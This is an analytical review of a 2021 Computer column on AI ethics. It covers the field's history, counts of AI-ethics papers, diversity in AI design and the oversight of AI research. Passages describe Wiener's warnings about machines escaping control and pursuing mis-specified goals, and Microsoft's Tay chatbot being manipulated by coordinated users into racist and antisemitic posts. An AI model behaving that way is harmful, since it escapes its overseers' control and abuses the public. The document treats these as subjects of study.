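# Jason Borenstein and coauthors on the long history of AI ethics

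## The history the authors tell and the papers they counted

AI ethics is the study of the moral problems that come with building and using artificial intelligence, such as whether a program that ranks patients treats them fairly, or who is responsible for what a chatbot tells the public. Most of the writing on such questions is recent. *AI Ethics: A Long History and a Recent Burst of Attention* (Borenstein, Grodzinsky and colleagues, 2021), a seven-page column in the magazine *Computer*, argues that the questions are much older, and picks out a few that deserve attention now that so many people are writing about them.

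Three of the five authors were professors of computer science: Frances Grodzinsky at Sacred Heart University, Keith Miller at the University of Missouri–St. Louis and Marty Wolf at Bemidji State University. Ayanna Howard chaired the School of Interactive Computing at Georgia Tech, where Jason Borenstein directed the graduate programs in research ethics. All five wrote a short introduction together and divided up the rest. Borenstein and Howard wrote about who should help design AI systems, Wolf and Grodzinsky about the oversight of AI research that affects the public, and Miller about whether some machines should count as persons. The magazine labeled the article as opinion, and its history is accordingly brief.

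### From an antiaircraft gun to a textbook

That history begins with Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who worked on the automatic control of an antiaircraft gun during the Second World War. One part of the gun had to track a plane, calculate where it was heading and pass the result to another part, which fired. The work led Wiener to cybernetics, his name for the science of systems that steer themselves by feedback. In his 1948 book of that name, he wrote that engineers could already build machines of almost any complexity, and that well before the atomic bombing of Nagasaki he had seen in them "another social potentiality of unheard-of importance for good and for evil". He published a second book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, in 1950.

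The column relies on the philosopher Terrell Bynum for its claim that these books founded computer ethics, the branch of applied ethics that studies moral problems which computers create or change. In *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics*, Bynum (2000) credited Wiener's 1950 book with an account of the purpose of human life, four principles of justice, a method for doing applied ethics and a set of worked topics. But he also reported that almost nobody developed any of it until the mid-1960s. In his longer account, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Ethics*, he wrote that other scholars ignored Wiener's foundation for decades and that no discipline called computer ethics existed from the 1940s through the 1960s. Wiener was a founder, then, in the sense that later scholars looked back and found their questions in his books.

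Wiener's work also predates the formal study of AI. The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 proposal by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon for a summer research project at Dartmouth College. Borenstein and colleagues take that proposal as the usual starting date for the field. In their account, AI was a topic within computer ethics before either field had a name.

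They give more room to fiction than to philosophy. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the usual source for the word "robot", has artificial beings revolt against humanity. They also cite Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics (1942) and list sixteen films, from *Metropolis* (1927) to *Blade Runner 2049* (2017). Scholarly interest, they conclude, is in some sense "merely catching up to popular culture". The chronology is fair enough, but it is a weak explanation of why scholars took up the subject, because the people in Bynum's history mostly didn't come to it through popular culture.

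The column mentions no scholarly work between the Dartmouth proposal and 1985, the years when computer ethics took shape. According to Bynum, crime and government snooping revived interest in the subject in the mid-1960s. Computer-aided bank robberies caught the attention of Donn Parker, a researcher at SRI International in California, who began collecting cases of misconduct by computer professionals. It seemed to him that people who entered the computer center "left their ethics at the door". Parker headed the committee that wrote a code of conduct for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American society of computing professionals, which adopted it in 1973.

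Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to the subject through his own program, ELIZA, which crudely imitated a psychotherapist in a first interview with a patient. Some psychiatrists took it as a sign that computers would soon provide therapy, and students and staff at MIT confided in it. Weizenbaum was appalled, and wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) in response. In *Computers, Information and Ethics*, an annotated bibliography of the field, Mitcham (1995) wrote that one of the book's two main theses is that people ought not to give certain tasks to computers, whether or not computers can do them. This is clearly AI ethics, so it is odd that a column about the long history of AI ethics omits it.

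The name came from a classroom. Walter Maner was teaching medical ethics in 1976 when he noticed that cases involving computers often raised considerations of their own. He proposed a separate branch of applied ethics for problems "aggravated, transformed or created by computer technology", called it computer ethics, and toured the United States with workshops and a self-published starter kit for teachers. (There is a rival claim. Müller (2022), in *The History of Digital Ethics*, gave the first use of the term, with a "probably", to a 1978 article by the philosopher Deborah Johnson. The two datings fit together if Maner used the phrase in teaching before Johnson used it in print.)

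In 1985 the field acquired its standard definition and its standard textbook. The definition came from James Moor's essay "What Is Computer Ethics?". Moor wrote that computers give people new things they can do, and people then find that they have no policy for doing them, or a bad one. He called this a policy vacuum. Filling it is the central task of computer ethics, and a conceptual muddle often makes this difficult, since people cannot settle what the rule should be until they have settled what sort of thing it covers. The textbook was Johnson's *Computer Ethics*, which set the research agenda for most of the next decade.

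Johnson and Maner disagreed about whether computers raise new moral problems. Maner held that some of the problems are wholly new and would not exist without computers. Johnson thought that computers give a "new twist" to familiar problems of ownership, power, privacy and responsibility, and that ordinary moral theories could handle them all. By 1999 she was predicting that computer ethics would disappear into general ethics. Bynum put Wiener in Maner's camp, as someone who expected computers to force people to re-examine the foundations of ethics. Borenstein and colleagues do not take up the dispute, although it affects how reassuring the long history should be. If Johnson was right, much of the work on AI's moral problems was done before anyone built the systems, but if Maner was right, some of it could not have been done by then.

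Bynum took part in the history he describes. He attended one of Maner's workshops in 1978, ran the essay competition that Moor won, and edited the special issue of the journal *Metaphilosophy* in which Moor's essay appeared. His history also lists Keith Miller, one of the column's five authors, among the people who advanced the field after 1985. So the column traces AI ethics through the history that computer ethicists tell about their own field. Müller, a philosopher of AI, agreed that Wiener had warned about AI before it had a name, but wrote that the ethics of AI became its own field "only quite recently", with a first conference in 2012.

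### The title count

To show the burst, Borenstein and colleagues searched Google Scholar for articles and books with both an ethics word ("ethics" or "ethical") and an AI term ("AI" or "artificial intelligence") in the title, and counted the results by year. The first hit is from 1985. The search found one more in 1986 and one in 1991, and nothing for eleven of the years up to 2001. The count was still only 10 in 2015, then rose to 21, 45, 128 and 334 over the next four years. It was 342 in 2020, but the search was done before that year ended, which is why the chart seems to flatten at the end. In total, the search found 81 items from 1985 to 2015 and 870 from 2016 to 2020, about 91% of the whole.

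The very first item is doubtful. The column's reference list gives it as an article by Bynum titled "Artificial intelligence, biology, and intentional states in computers and ethics". In the PhilArchive catalogue the title stops sooner: Bynum (1985), in *Artificial intelligence, biology, and intentional states*, has no ethics word, and the references that the catalogue shows are to philosophers of mind and language such as John Searle, Thomas Nagel and Saul Kripke. The extra words almost certainly come from the name of the special issue that carried the article, *Computers and Ethics*. That same issue did contain work on the ethics of AI. Mitcham listed its contents, among them Dan Lloyd's "Frankenstein's Children: Artificial Intelligence and Human Value" and William Bechtel's "Attributing Responsibility to Computer Systems". Neither title has the right pair of words. For 1985, then, the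 search seems to have picked up a paper on the philosophy of mind and passed over two on the subject. (The 1986 item is sounder, and is probably LaChat's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*.)

One stray article makes little difference to a total of 951, but it shows a wider problem with searching titles, which is that authors have changed the words they use. The search misses Moor's 2006 article "The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics", along with anything that its author called robot ethics or computer ethics. Of the column's own 21 references, only Bynum's 1985 article has both kinds of word in its title, and only in the form that the column prints. The search would not count *Gender Shades*, the best-known study of racial and gender bias in face analysis, or any of the five authors' earlier papers that the column cites.

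In *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) measured something close to how much a title search misses. Among AI papers whose abstracts they could obtain, ethics-related keywords that appeared in the abstract also appeared in the title 11.5% of the time. The amount of writing on AI ethics in any year was therefore probably several times what Borenstein and colleagues found. A constant shortfall would not change the shape of the curve. But the shortfall probably varied, because "AI ethics" became the fashionable label during the surge while older work went under other names, so some of the curve's steepness comes from relabelling.

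The column also doesn't compare its count with the growth of AI research as a whole, which would have raised the count even if AI ethics had kept a fixed share of the field. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the yearly output of five leading AI conferences rose tenfold, from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024. The column's title count rose nearly twenty-eightfold in half the time, from 12 in 2014 to 334 in 2019. The comparison is rough because conference papers and Google Scholar records are different populations, but the gap is too wide for the growth of AI research alone to explain.

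In 2017, when Borenstein and colleagues' curve was already climbing, the people who built AI systems were publishing little of the work behind the rise. Prates and colleagues searched the titles of 110,108 papers from leading venues in AI, robotics and computing, and removed irrelevant matches by hand. Their 28 keywords ranged from "ethics" and "moral" to "privacy", "unemployment" and "fooled", a much broader search than the column's. For 2017 they found eight papers at AAAI, nine at IJCAI, three at NIPS (now NeurIPS) and three at ICML, the four big general conferences on AI and machine learning. That was roughly 1% of papers or less at each. Matches were somewhat more common in computing journals; *Computer*, where the column later appeared, had five that year. Prates and colleagues concluded that ethics had been missing from the main tracks of the flagship conferences for decades, regardless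 of what happened in workshops.

Two conferences on AI ethics, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), started in 2018. According to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), they had published 1,775 papers between them by July 2025, nearly twice the column's total for all years and all outlets.

The newest figures that include a share of all papers are in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey of AI. Its compilers used keywords to find papers on "responsible AI", which they define as covering privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety, at six conferences: AIES, FAccT and four general ones. They found 329 in 2019, by coincidence almost the same as the column's figure for that year, and 1,521 in 2025. At the general conferences, though, the share of such papers has been flat since 2019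 and was about 8% in 2025. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which counts AI ethics separately from AI safety, reports that the number of ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, but that they made up between 5% and 7% of accepted papers in every year of that period.

The 1% figure for 2017 and the 8% figure for 2019 don't show an eightfold jump, because they rely on different keywords and methods. The later series are consistent with each other and date the surge fairly well. AI ethics grew faster than AI as a whole for a few years in the late 2010s. Since about 2019 it has grown at the same pace as the rest of the field, which is still very fast in absolute terms. The column appeared just as the relative surge was ending.

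### What the authors made of the surge

After counting 870 papers, Borenstein and colleagues write that when a field has a sudden burst of publications, it is important to attend to the most significant issues and trends; otherwise "we can be overwhelmed by minutia and spurious, overhyped speculations". They do not name a trivial or overhyped paper, and they did not sample the 870 to see how many were either. The remark is therefore unsupported as a finding about the literature, though it does give a reason for choosing three questions and leaving the rest.

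The sentence does cite one paper, by three of the five coauthors. In *This "Ethical Trap" is for Roboticists, Not Robots*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) asked when a researcher may fairly describe a machine as making ethical decisions. Any computer program chooses between options, but they argued that an ethical decision has to be part of a process by which the agent develops ethical expertise, and that a program that merely picks the option its designer scored highest has no such process. They applied this test to the publicity around an experiment in which a robot tried to keep simulated humans from falling into a hole, and judged it misleading to suggest that the robot was making ethical decisions.

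Alan Winfield, the roboticist behind the experiment, described it more carefully than the publicity did. On Robohub, a robotics website, he called the machine "minimally ethical" and added that he was not claiming it was ethical in any formal sense that an ethicist might accept. He also described runs in which two robots playing humans were in danger and the rescuing robot dithered and saved neither. So the hype that Miller and colleagues had in mind was the habit of crediting present machines with moral abilities they lack. The reference does not support reading "overhyped speculations" as a criticism of worries about superintelligent machines.

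Müller also thought at the time that there was probably some hype already. He noted that in 2019 the consultancy Gartner had placed digital ethics at the "peak of inflated expectations", the point on its chart after which attention usually falls. He disagreed with the placement because serious policy work was only starting. The conference figures support him so far, at least on the number of papers.

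None of the column's three questions is about people losing control of AI, even though its history opens with Wiener and goes on to *R.U.R.*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Loss of control was the danger Wiener spelled out most fully. In his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) began by rejecting the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what someone put in. His evidence was a program that played checkers. It scored each possible move by weighing several factors, such as pieces won or lost and the mobility of the pieces, and from time to time it went back over past games and adjusted the weights to favor whatever had led to wins. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener wrote that such machines escape "from the completely effective control" of their makers.

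Wiener thought speed made this dangerous. People might not understand why a machine did something until long after it had finished, just as a driver who reacts too slowly may hit a wall before he can stop. A machine that people cannot stop in time will carry out the goal they gave it, including any mistakes in it. In one of Wiener's examples, an owner programs his bottle factory for maximum output and is bankrupted by bottles he cannot sell. In another, a machine learns to wage nuclear war from war games and wins by the games' scoring at the cost of national survival. Wiener drew the lesson from old stories in which magic grants wishes literally, including "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and "The Monkey's Paw". If people cannot intervene once the machine is running, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

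Borenstein and colleagues cite Wiener's two books but not this article. Their paper is only seven pages long, and they present their questions as three among many. Still, researchers have since moved heavily toward the broad area that includes Wiener's worry. *Whose Safety?* counted 34 papers on AI safety in 2020, or 0.5% of accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%, by which time safety had overtaken ethics. Stanford HAI likewise found that security and safety was the largest of its four topics in 2025, with 641 papers. Both categories cover much besides loss of control, so the figures show where researchers' interest went but not how much of it concerned Wiener's worry.

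## Who takes part in designing AI systems

The column's first question is who should take part in designing AI systems. Borenstein and Howard, who wrote this part, call it one of the most pressing ethical issues in AI. They come to it through more familiar problems: biased software, harm that falls mostly on poor people and people of color, and "dual use", the potential for a beneficial system to be used for harm. Their example of dual use is a program that recommends medical services. A hospital could use it to find the most beneficial care for each patient, or to turn patients away and protect its revenue. They say the question of who designs AI underlies many of these problems.

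The link between who takes part in design and dual use is weak. A patient advocate on the design team might foresee the misuse, but the hospital's managers choose it later, and Borenstein and colleagues explicitly exclude decisions about deployment and use from their discussion. Participation in design is more closely linked to bias, and most of the argument depends on that link.

### The argument from shared blind spots

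Borenstein and coauthors argue that designers put their own values into what they build, often without noticing. For example, a designer who has checked a program for bias against one group may not think it necessary to check for bias against another. Bias against combinations of groups is also easy to miss, since a tool can be fairly accurate for women overall and still work badly for Black or Asian women. Borenstein and coauthors do not accuse designers of bad intent. They argue that people struggle to spot their own biases when everyone in the room has a similar background, because their colleagues have the same blind spots and groupthink is likely.

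The column recommends that sociologists, economists, philosophers, lawyers and scholars of gender and race work alongside engineers in designing AI systems. It also calls for more variety in the gender and race of the designers themselves, and for a larger role for the Global South, which often has no say in decisions about new technology. Finally, it proposes that designers involve the public by asking "What can we design with you?" instead of "What can we design for you?" This approach is called participatory design, in which designers develop a system together with the people who will use it or feel its effects.

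Companies have tried to include more people in designing AI systems, but the column's two authors write that "the needle has only twitched a little". They add that inviting people to take part does little good if their participation is token and changes nothing. They say there are no simple solutions, but they hope for a cultural shift in which engineers accept that a seemingly technical problem may require working with communities they don't usually consult.

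The column makes two arguments for including diverse people in the design of AI systems. The first is that mixed teams make fewer mistakes, which evidence could support or refute. The second is that people whose lives a system shapes should have a say in it, even if their participation improves nothing. The column moves between the two, and at one point turns the first into a strict condition, claiming that AI cannot make better decisions than humans unless diverse voices contribute to the design. Its evidence does not support a claim that strong.

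### The earlier paper on robots

Much of this comes from an earlier paper by Howard and Borenstein, *The Ugly Truth About Ourselves and Our Robot Creations* (2017). They collected examples of biased software, such as a passport system that wrongly registered an Asian applicant's eyes as closed, and asked what would happen when similar software controlled machines that move around. They worked through three cases, each partly a prediction.

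A robot peacekeeper patrolling a crowded street could not watch everyone equally closely, so it would need a rule for whom to watch most. Its developers might copy the profiling that human police officers use, which would give the robot the same biases. A self-driving car that could not avoid a crash would have to endanger someone, and any rule for choosing whom would rank the value of lives. A medical robot might have to decide whether to treat a child or an older adult first. Reasonable people disagree about such choices, and Howard and Borenstein expected programmers' biases to influence how robots made them.

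Borenstein and coauthors recommend that designers involve the public, especially the people a robot is most likely to affect, as one project did by designing a companion robot with older adults who had depression. They also recommend that teams mix disciplines and include people trained to recognize implicit bias. A city thinking of buying a robot peacekeeper, they say, should require proof that residents of large cities had a say in its design. This proposal is more concrete than anything in the column, because it gives the buyer a reason not to buy.

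Other remedies test the machine, regardless of who built it. A hospital could compare a medical robot's decisions and quality of care across patients of different races and genders. An auditor could run what the paper calls a litmus test, changing only the race in a robot's input and checking whether its decision changes. A robot could also record the reasons for its decisions, so that people could look for bias before it acted. The column leaves these remedies out, so its case seems to depend more on the make-up of the team than the earlier paper's did. The earlier paper also quoted the view that careful algorithm design can make computers fairer than typical human decision-makers, even with biased data.

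The earlier paper lists labels supplied by "crowdsourced masses" among the sources of bias in AI. Public participation can therefore introduce prejudice as well as correct it, depending on whom the designers invite and what they ask.

### The evidence the column cites

The column cites two studies for its claim that a lack of diversity among designers has contributed to AI failures. The first, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial systems that classify a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru built a new set of faces balanced by gender and skin type because two existing benchmarks consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other). The systems misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. A single accuracy figure for everyone would have hidden most of this difference,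 so the results strongly support the column's point about combinations of groups.

The second study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a widely used health care program that picks out patients with complex needs for extra help. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. This disparity arose because the program predicted the cost of a patient's care, and people with poor access to care cost less than their illness would suggest. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

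Howard and Borenstein's litmus test would not have revealed the problem, because the program did not use race as an input and so there was no race value to change. Their other test, comparing outcomes between groups, would have revealed it and is close to what the researchers did.

The column cites a 2019 report on the make-up of the workforce, *Discriminating Systems*, by West, Whittaker and Crawford at the AI Now Institute in New York. According to the report, women made up 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google, and 18% of authors at leading AI conferences. Black workers were 2.5% of Google's whole workforce and 4% of Facebook's and of Microsoft's.

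*Gender Shades* and the health-care study measured what the software did, and *Discriminating Systems* counted who worked in the industry, so none of the three shows that different teams would have built better systems. A more mixed team would plausibly have tested its software on darker-skinned women, or asked whether cost was a fair measure of need, but a homogeneous team with a better checklist could have done both. A study would have to vary the people and the data independently to separate the two explanations.

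### An experiment on programmers and data

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, came close to doing this. They asked each of about 400 machine learning engineers to write a program that predicts people's math performance from biographical details on a job application. Most were attending a university bootcamp, and the rest were freelancers. Each program then made predictions for 20,000 new people whose real test scores the researchers knew. The researchers also fed in pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender.

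They randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One received training data with a realistic flaw, an unrepresentative sample of people. Another received data without the flaw. The other two received the flawed data with either a reminder alone that algorithms can be biased or the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for unrepresentative samples.

Biased predictions came mostly from the biased data. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder when they had it. The reminder made the programs more accurate, mainly by making their errors less erratic, but it hardly reduced bias. The technical paper reduced bias among engineers who understood it, though most did not follow its advice. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or people who scored low on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code.

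The Columbia researchers did find that engineers of the same gender tended to make similar mistakes. Averaging the predictions of two men repeated their shared errors, whereas averaging a man's and a woman's cancelled some of them out and gave better predictions. VentureBeat's headline, *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, presented this as a finding about individuals, although the article itself said that individuals were more or less equally biased. The result gives the column some support because it shows an advantage of mixed pairs over same-gender pairs. But the benefit came from averaging the predictions of finished programs and did not require anyone to notice a colleague's blind spot.

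The experiment is poor evidence about some of the groups that matter most to the column. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, or some twenty people, which is too few to say much about them separately. (Cowgill and colleagues note that their sample was still slightly more diverse than American software engineers as a whole.)

*Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (2021), a broader reply published the next year, points out that the engineers worked alone on a problem someone else had defined. The researchers had chosen what to predict, how to score it and which facts about each person to supply, and they had disguised the names of those facts. This removed the main ways diversity is supposed to help. People from different backgrounds may know different things, but that helps little in a task with fixed steps. When they work together, they may also share information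 more fully and question one another more than a uniform group, whose members tend to assume that everyone already knows and agrees. The engineers could do neither because each worked alone.

The same paper places the health-care error at an earlier stage, problem formulation, when an organization decides what its system is for and what it should predict. Someone chose cost as a stand-in for need before programmers wrote any code, biased or not. The experiment did not test whether mixed groups help at this stage.

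This reply defends the column's claim against refutation without showing that it is true, and it also narrows the claim. The reply concedes that the experiment resembles many real jobs, in which engineers solve a problem that others have set. Hiring a more diverse set of engineers into such jobs would probably do little about bias. The diversity that matters is among the people who choose the target, and in many organizations they are not the engineers. A mixed group will not necessarily do better, either. The paper reports that, across many fields, reviews of studies on social diversity and team performance find effects ranging from positive to slightly negative, with better results where power is fairly equal and leaders support inclusion.

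### Later studies of teams

Researchers have since studied teams more directly, but their studies have not settled the question. For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) interviewed 25 people from four AI teams at a software company operating in Brazil and Portugal. The interviewees said diversity helped teams identify bias, brought empathy to the work and widened the range of solutions they considered. The interviews are good evidence of how diversity might help, but the study did not compare the bias of the systems that different teams built. Practitioners in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) also named limited diversity among developers as a warning sign of bias, and stressed that they meant more than demographics.

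Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, ran an experiment on deciding what a system will do, the stage at which, according to the reply, diversity should matter. They randomly paired 54 software students and asked each pair to rank 24 possible features of an AI system for approving loans. Eight features promoted fairness, eight threatened it (one singled out applicants from low-income neighborhoods for extra scrutiny) and eight were neutral. They then compared the 13 pairs in which at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+ with the 14 in which both were heterosexual.

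The LGBTQ-diverse pairs firmly rejected more of the eight unfair features than the other pairs did, an average of 5.23 against 4.29, but they gave top priority to fewer of the fair ones, 1.69 against 2.21. The two groups made almost the same number of clear mistakes (rejecting a fair feature or giving an unfair one top priority), with 2.15 and 2.29 per pair. Magalhães and colleagues did not run significance tests because there were so few pairs, and they acknowledged that other differences between the groups could explain the results. The paper's title claims more than these numbers support. The design is still good, and a larger version with working engineers would be the most useful next study on this question.

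### Participation without power

The main objection to inviting the public to take part is that a company can listen and then do what it had already planned. Sloane and colleagues made this case in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), warning of "participation-washing", the use of people's involvement to make a system look legitimate. They also pointed out that much participation in AI is work, often unpaid or unrecognized, such as labeling data. Delgado and colleagues reviewed participatory AI projects in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) and found that most consulted people about their preferences but left the important decisions to the designers.

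The column anticipates the objection with its remark about tokenism but does not say who should have the power to change a design. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* adds the worry that taking part may lead a community to trust a system more, which is a bad result if the consultation was for show and the system does not deserve the trust. One reply is that consultation can still improve a system by giving designers information they lacked, even when participants have no veto. That answers the argument about mistakes but not the one about having a say, which would require something like Howard and Borenstein's purchasing rule, so that a system built without the public loses its buyer.

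AI companies have tried consultation on a larger scale. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own, and found that the first was less biased on a standard test and about equally capable. The effect on Anthropic's product was small. In 2024 the company added a principle about respecting disability rights to the rules for Claude 3. In 2025 OpenAI compared the views of more than 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It reported that participants mostly agreed with the document, and it adopted some changes where they disagreed. Both projects are consultation in Delgado and colleagues' sense, because the company set the questions and decided which answers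 to use.

### Howard's position in 2026

Magalhães and colleagues wrote in 2026 that women, racialized people, disabled people and LGBTQIA+ people remain particularly underrepresented in software engineering. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades* and co-founded a nonprofit that supports Black people in AI, has also continued to stress the role of data. In Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), she said that the internet, from which AI models learn, "represents hegemonic views".

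Howard has come to address a wider audience than designers. Shortly before the column appeared, she told Demaitre (2020), in *Sex, Race, and Robots author Ayanna Howard*, that "Bias in AI is the responsibility of the designer". According to the description on Woodslane's *Rebooting the Machines* page, her 2026 book argues that AI comes without a moral center and that everyone shares responsibility for supplying one, since most developers are not trained ethicists. The description also calls her a longtime AI optimist who now sees the technology moving toward dystopia.

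In August 2026 Howard became president of Spelman College, a historically Black women's college in Atlanta. Two months earlier she had repeated the column's complaint in an interview for *Spelman's new president has some thoughts on AI* (Dalton, 2026): "You don't have people asking the right questions in the rooms". Her example was campus security cameras with facial recognition, a technology that has wrongly identified Black and brown people as criminal suspects. The people in that room would decide whether and how a college should use such a system, the kind of decision she and Borenstein had set aside in 2021.

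## Microsoft's Tay and the oversight of AI research on the public

Wolf and Grodzinsky wrote the next part of the column, which is about the people on whom companies and universities try out their AI. Their example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and withdrew within a day. The column builds on an earlier analysis of the case, *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky, 2017).

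### Tay's day on Twitter

Microsoft launched Tay on March 23, 2016, on Twitter and other social platforms. The company gave it the personality of a flippant teenager and wanted it to learn people's speech habits by talking with them. Tay soon had more than 50,000 Twitter followers and had sent over 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). Some of the tweets were racist, sexist or antisemitic, and one praised Hitler. Microsoft shut Tay down after less than 24 hours.

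Two days after the launch, Peter Lee of Microsoft Research published the company's explanation. He wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability in Tay, and that Microsoft took full responsibility for not foreseeing the possibility. By his account, the team had built in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. Microsoft also had some reason for confidence, since it already ran a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China.

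The attack doesn't fully explain Tay's behavior. A journalist at MIT Technology Review got an obscene reply about Taylor Swift after only doubting that Tay could summarize an encyclopedia entry. The magazine also reported an expert's view that Tay should have had filters from the start to stop it from discussing words such as "Holocaust". Any filtering Lee's team had done evidently missed some obvious cases.

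### Software that keeps changing

Wolf and colleagues saw Tay as a symptom of a problem with what they call learning software, which changes its own program in response to its interactions. Developers test ordinary software against a specification before releasing it, and the code then stays the same until they change it. When a user reports an error, the developers can usually trace it to a particular piece of code and fix it. Learning software keeps changing after release. It typically contains a neural network, and its developers may be unable to tell what in the network produced a bad reply, let alone correct it quickly.

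They argued that Lee's defense was therefore irrelevant. Microsoft may not have foreseen this particular attack, but it should have expected Tay to do something unforeseen. Developers of learning software therefore have an extra "burden of care", and not knowing what a program will do does not excuse releasing it.

The three authors had been making similar arguments for years. In 2008 they argued that designers, buyers, trainers and anyone who deploys an artificial agent share responsibility for avoiding harm, and that ignorance of how the agent will behave is an ethical lapse. In 2011 they wrote that the gains from making agents adapt as humans do did not justify the "enormous risks", and that they would prefer agents to be "boringly predictable". But a language model is useful because it can answer questions that its developers never thought of, and a boringly predictable one would be a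 much worse tool.

The more modest, practical advice from Borenstein and coauthors was that Microsoft should have started Tay in a controlled setting with volunteers and had people monitor its output closely, at least on the first day. If staff had stopped the offensive tweets before the public saw them, the attackers would have had no audience and would not have known whether they were succeeding.

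Tay posted 96,000 tweets in a day, or about 4,000 an hour. If each tweet took ten seconds to review, about a dozen people working at once could have kept up. This method would not work for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but it could still cover a small first release.

The diagnosis is less certain than the advice. MIT Technology Review attributed some of the trouble to Tay repeating comments that people sent it. Repeating what a user types is not learning, and Tay's developers could have removed the feature before launch. Nobody outside Microsoft knows how many of the bad tweets came from repetition rather than learning.

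### What a review board would have asked

In the column, Wolf and Grodzinsky treat Tay as an experiment on people that no outside body had to approve. Universities have committees called institutional review boards (IRBs), which must approve research on human subjects (the people whom researchers study or whose data they collect) before the work starts.

The US rules are in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). A review board needs at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a research plan, require changes or reject it. Before approving a plan, the board must find that it keeps risks to subjects low, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the importance of the knowledge sought, and that subjects are chosen fairly. The board also checks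 the arrangements for informed consent and privacy.

Wolf and Grodzinsky make this standard sound stricter than it is when they write that the IRB's job is to ensure that subjects face no risk beyond that of normal daily life. The regulations use that comparison to define "minimal risk", a category that boards use, for example, to decide which studies can have a faster review. Boards may approve riskier research, such as a trial of a new cancer drug, if the benefits justify it.

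The column also misdates the Tuskegee syphilis study, which it cites as a reminder that some experiments should not take place. It gives the year as 1936, which may come from a 1936 paper about the study. According to the CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, the US Public Health Service began the study in 1932. The study enrolled 600 Black men in Alabama, 399 of whom had syphilis, without their informed consent. Researchers told the men they were being treated for "bad blood" and did not offer them penicillin even after it became the treatment of choice. The study ended in 1972, after the Associated Press exposed it. The wrong date doesn't affect the column's argument, but the mistake about risk weakens it, because it leaves out the weighing of risks against benefits that IRBs exist to do.

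According to Borenstein and colleagues, Tay exposes two gaps in this system, one of which is private industry. The federal rules cover research that a government agency conducts, supports or regulates, so a company that pays for its own chatbot usually needs no approval. Some companies have set up reviews voluntarily, but they can choose which projects to review. Microsoft Research's *Ethics Review Program & IRB* dates the company's own program to 2013, three years before Tay, and its registered IRB to 2017. Both serve academic research, but Tay was a joint project of Microsoft's research division and its search engine, Bing. Facebook also developed an internal process, which two employees described in a paper. The Future of Privacy Forum welcomed that paper as a step forward in *Examining Ethics, Privacy, and Research Reviews*.

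The other gap is that Tay's subjects were whoever happened to be on Twitter. Nobody recruited them, and many only read what Tay posted.

This gap is wider than the column suggests. Under the federal definition, a human subject is a person about whom a researcher obtains information. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, a paper on a new kind of ethics review at Stanford University, report that IRBs such as Stanford's therefore exclude projects that study an algorithm instead of human behavior. Microsoft could have said that it was studying Tay, and a university board might then have decided that the project was outside its remit. This makes the 2017 paper's claim that a board would probably have objected less certain. People who merely read the tweets would not have counted as subjects in any case.

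Wolf and Grodzinsky want reviewers to assess the risks of AI research to society as well as to subjects, and worry that IRB members know too little about AI to do it. The regulations are a bigger obstacle, because they direct boards not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. Extending the present IRB rules to companies would protect more research subjects, but it would not make anyone responsible for assessing the risks to society.

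### The demand for proof of benefit

Wolf and Grodzinsky go much further at the end of the column. They argue that AI development is experimental, and that some AI should not exist because some experiments should not take place. They conclude that no project may go ahead without a "clear and convincing argument that humanity will be better off with the AI".

Borenstein and coauthors ask "those involved" to consider whether a project should exist, but they do not say who has to be convinced. This seems to leave the decision to the project's developers, who have the most reason to say yes. An IRB could not take over the decision under the present rules. A government agency could, but it would have to predict the effects of every AI project in its country, including those that have hardly begun.

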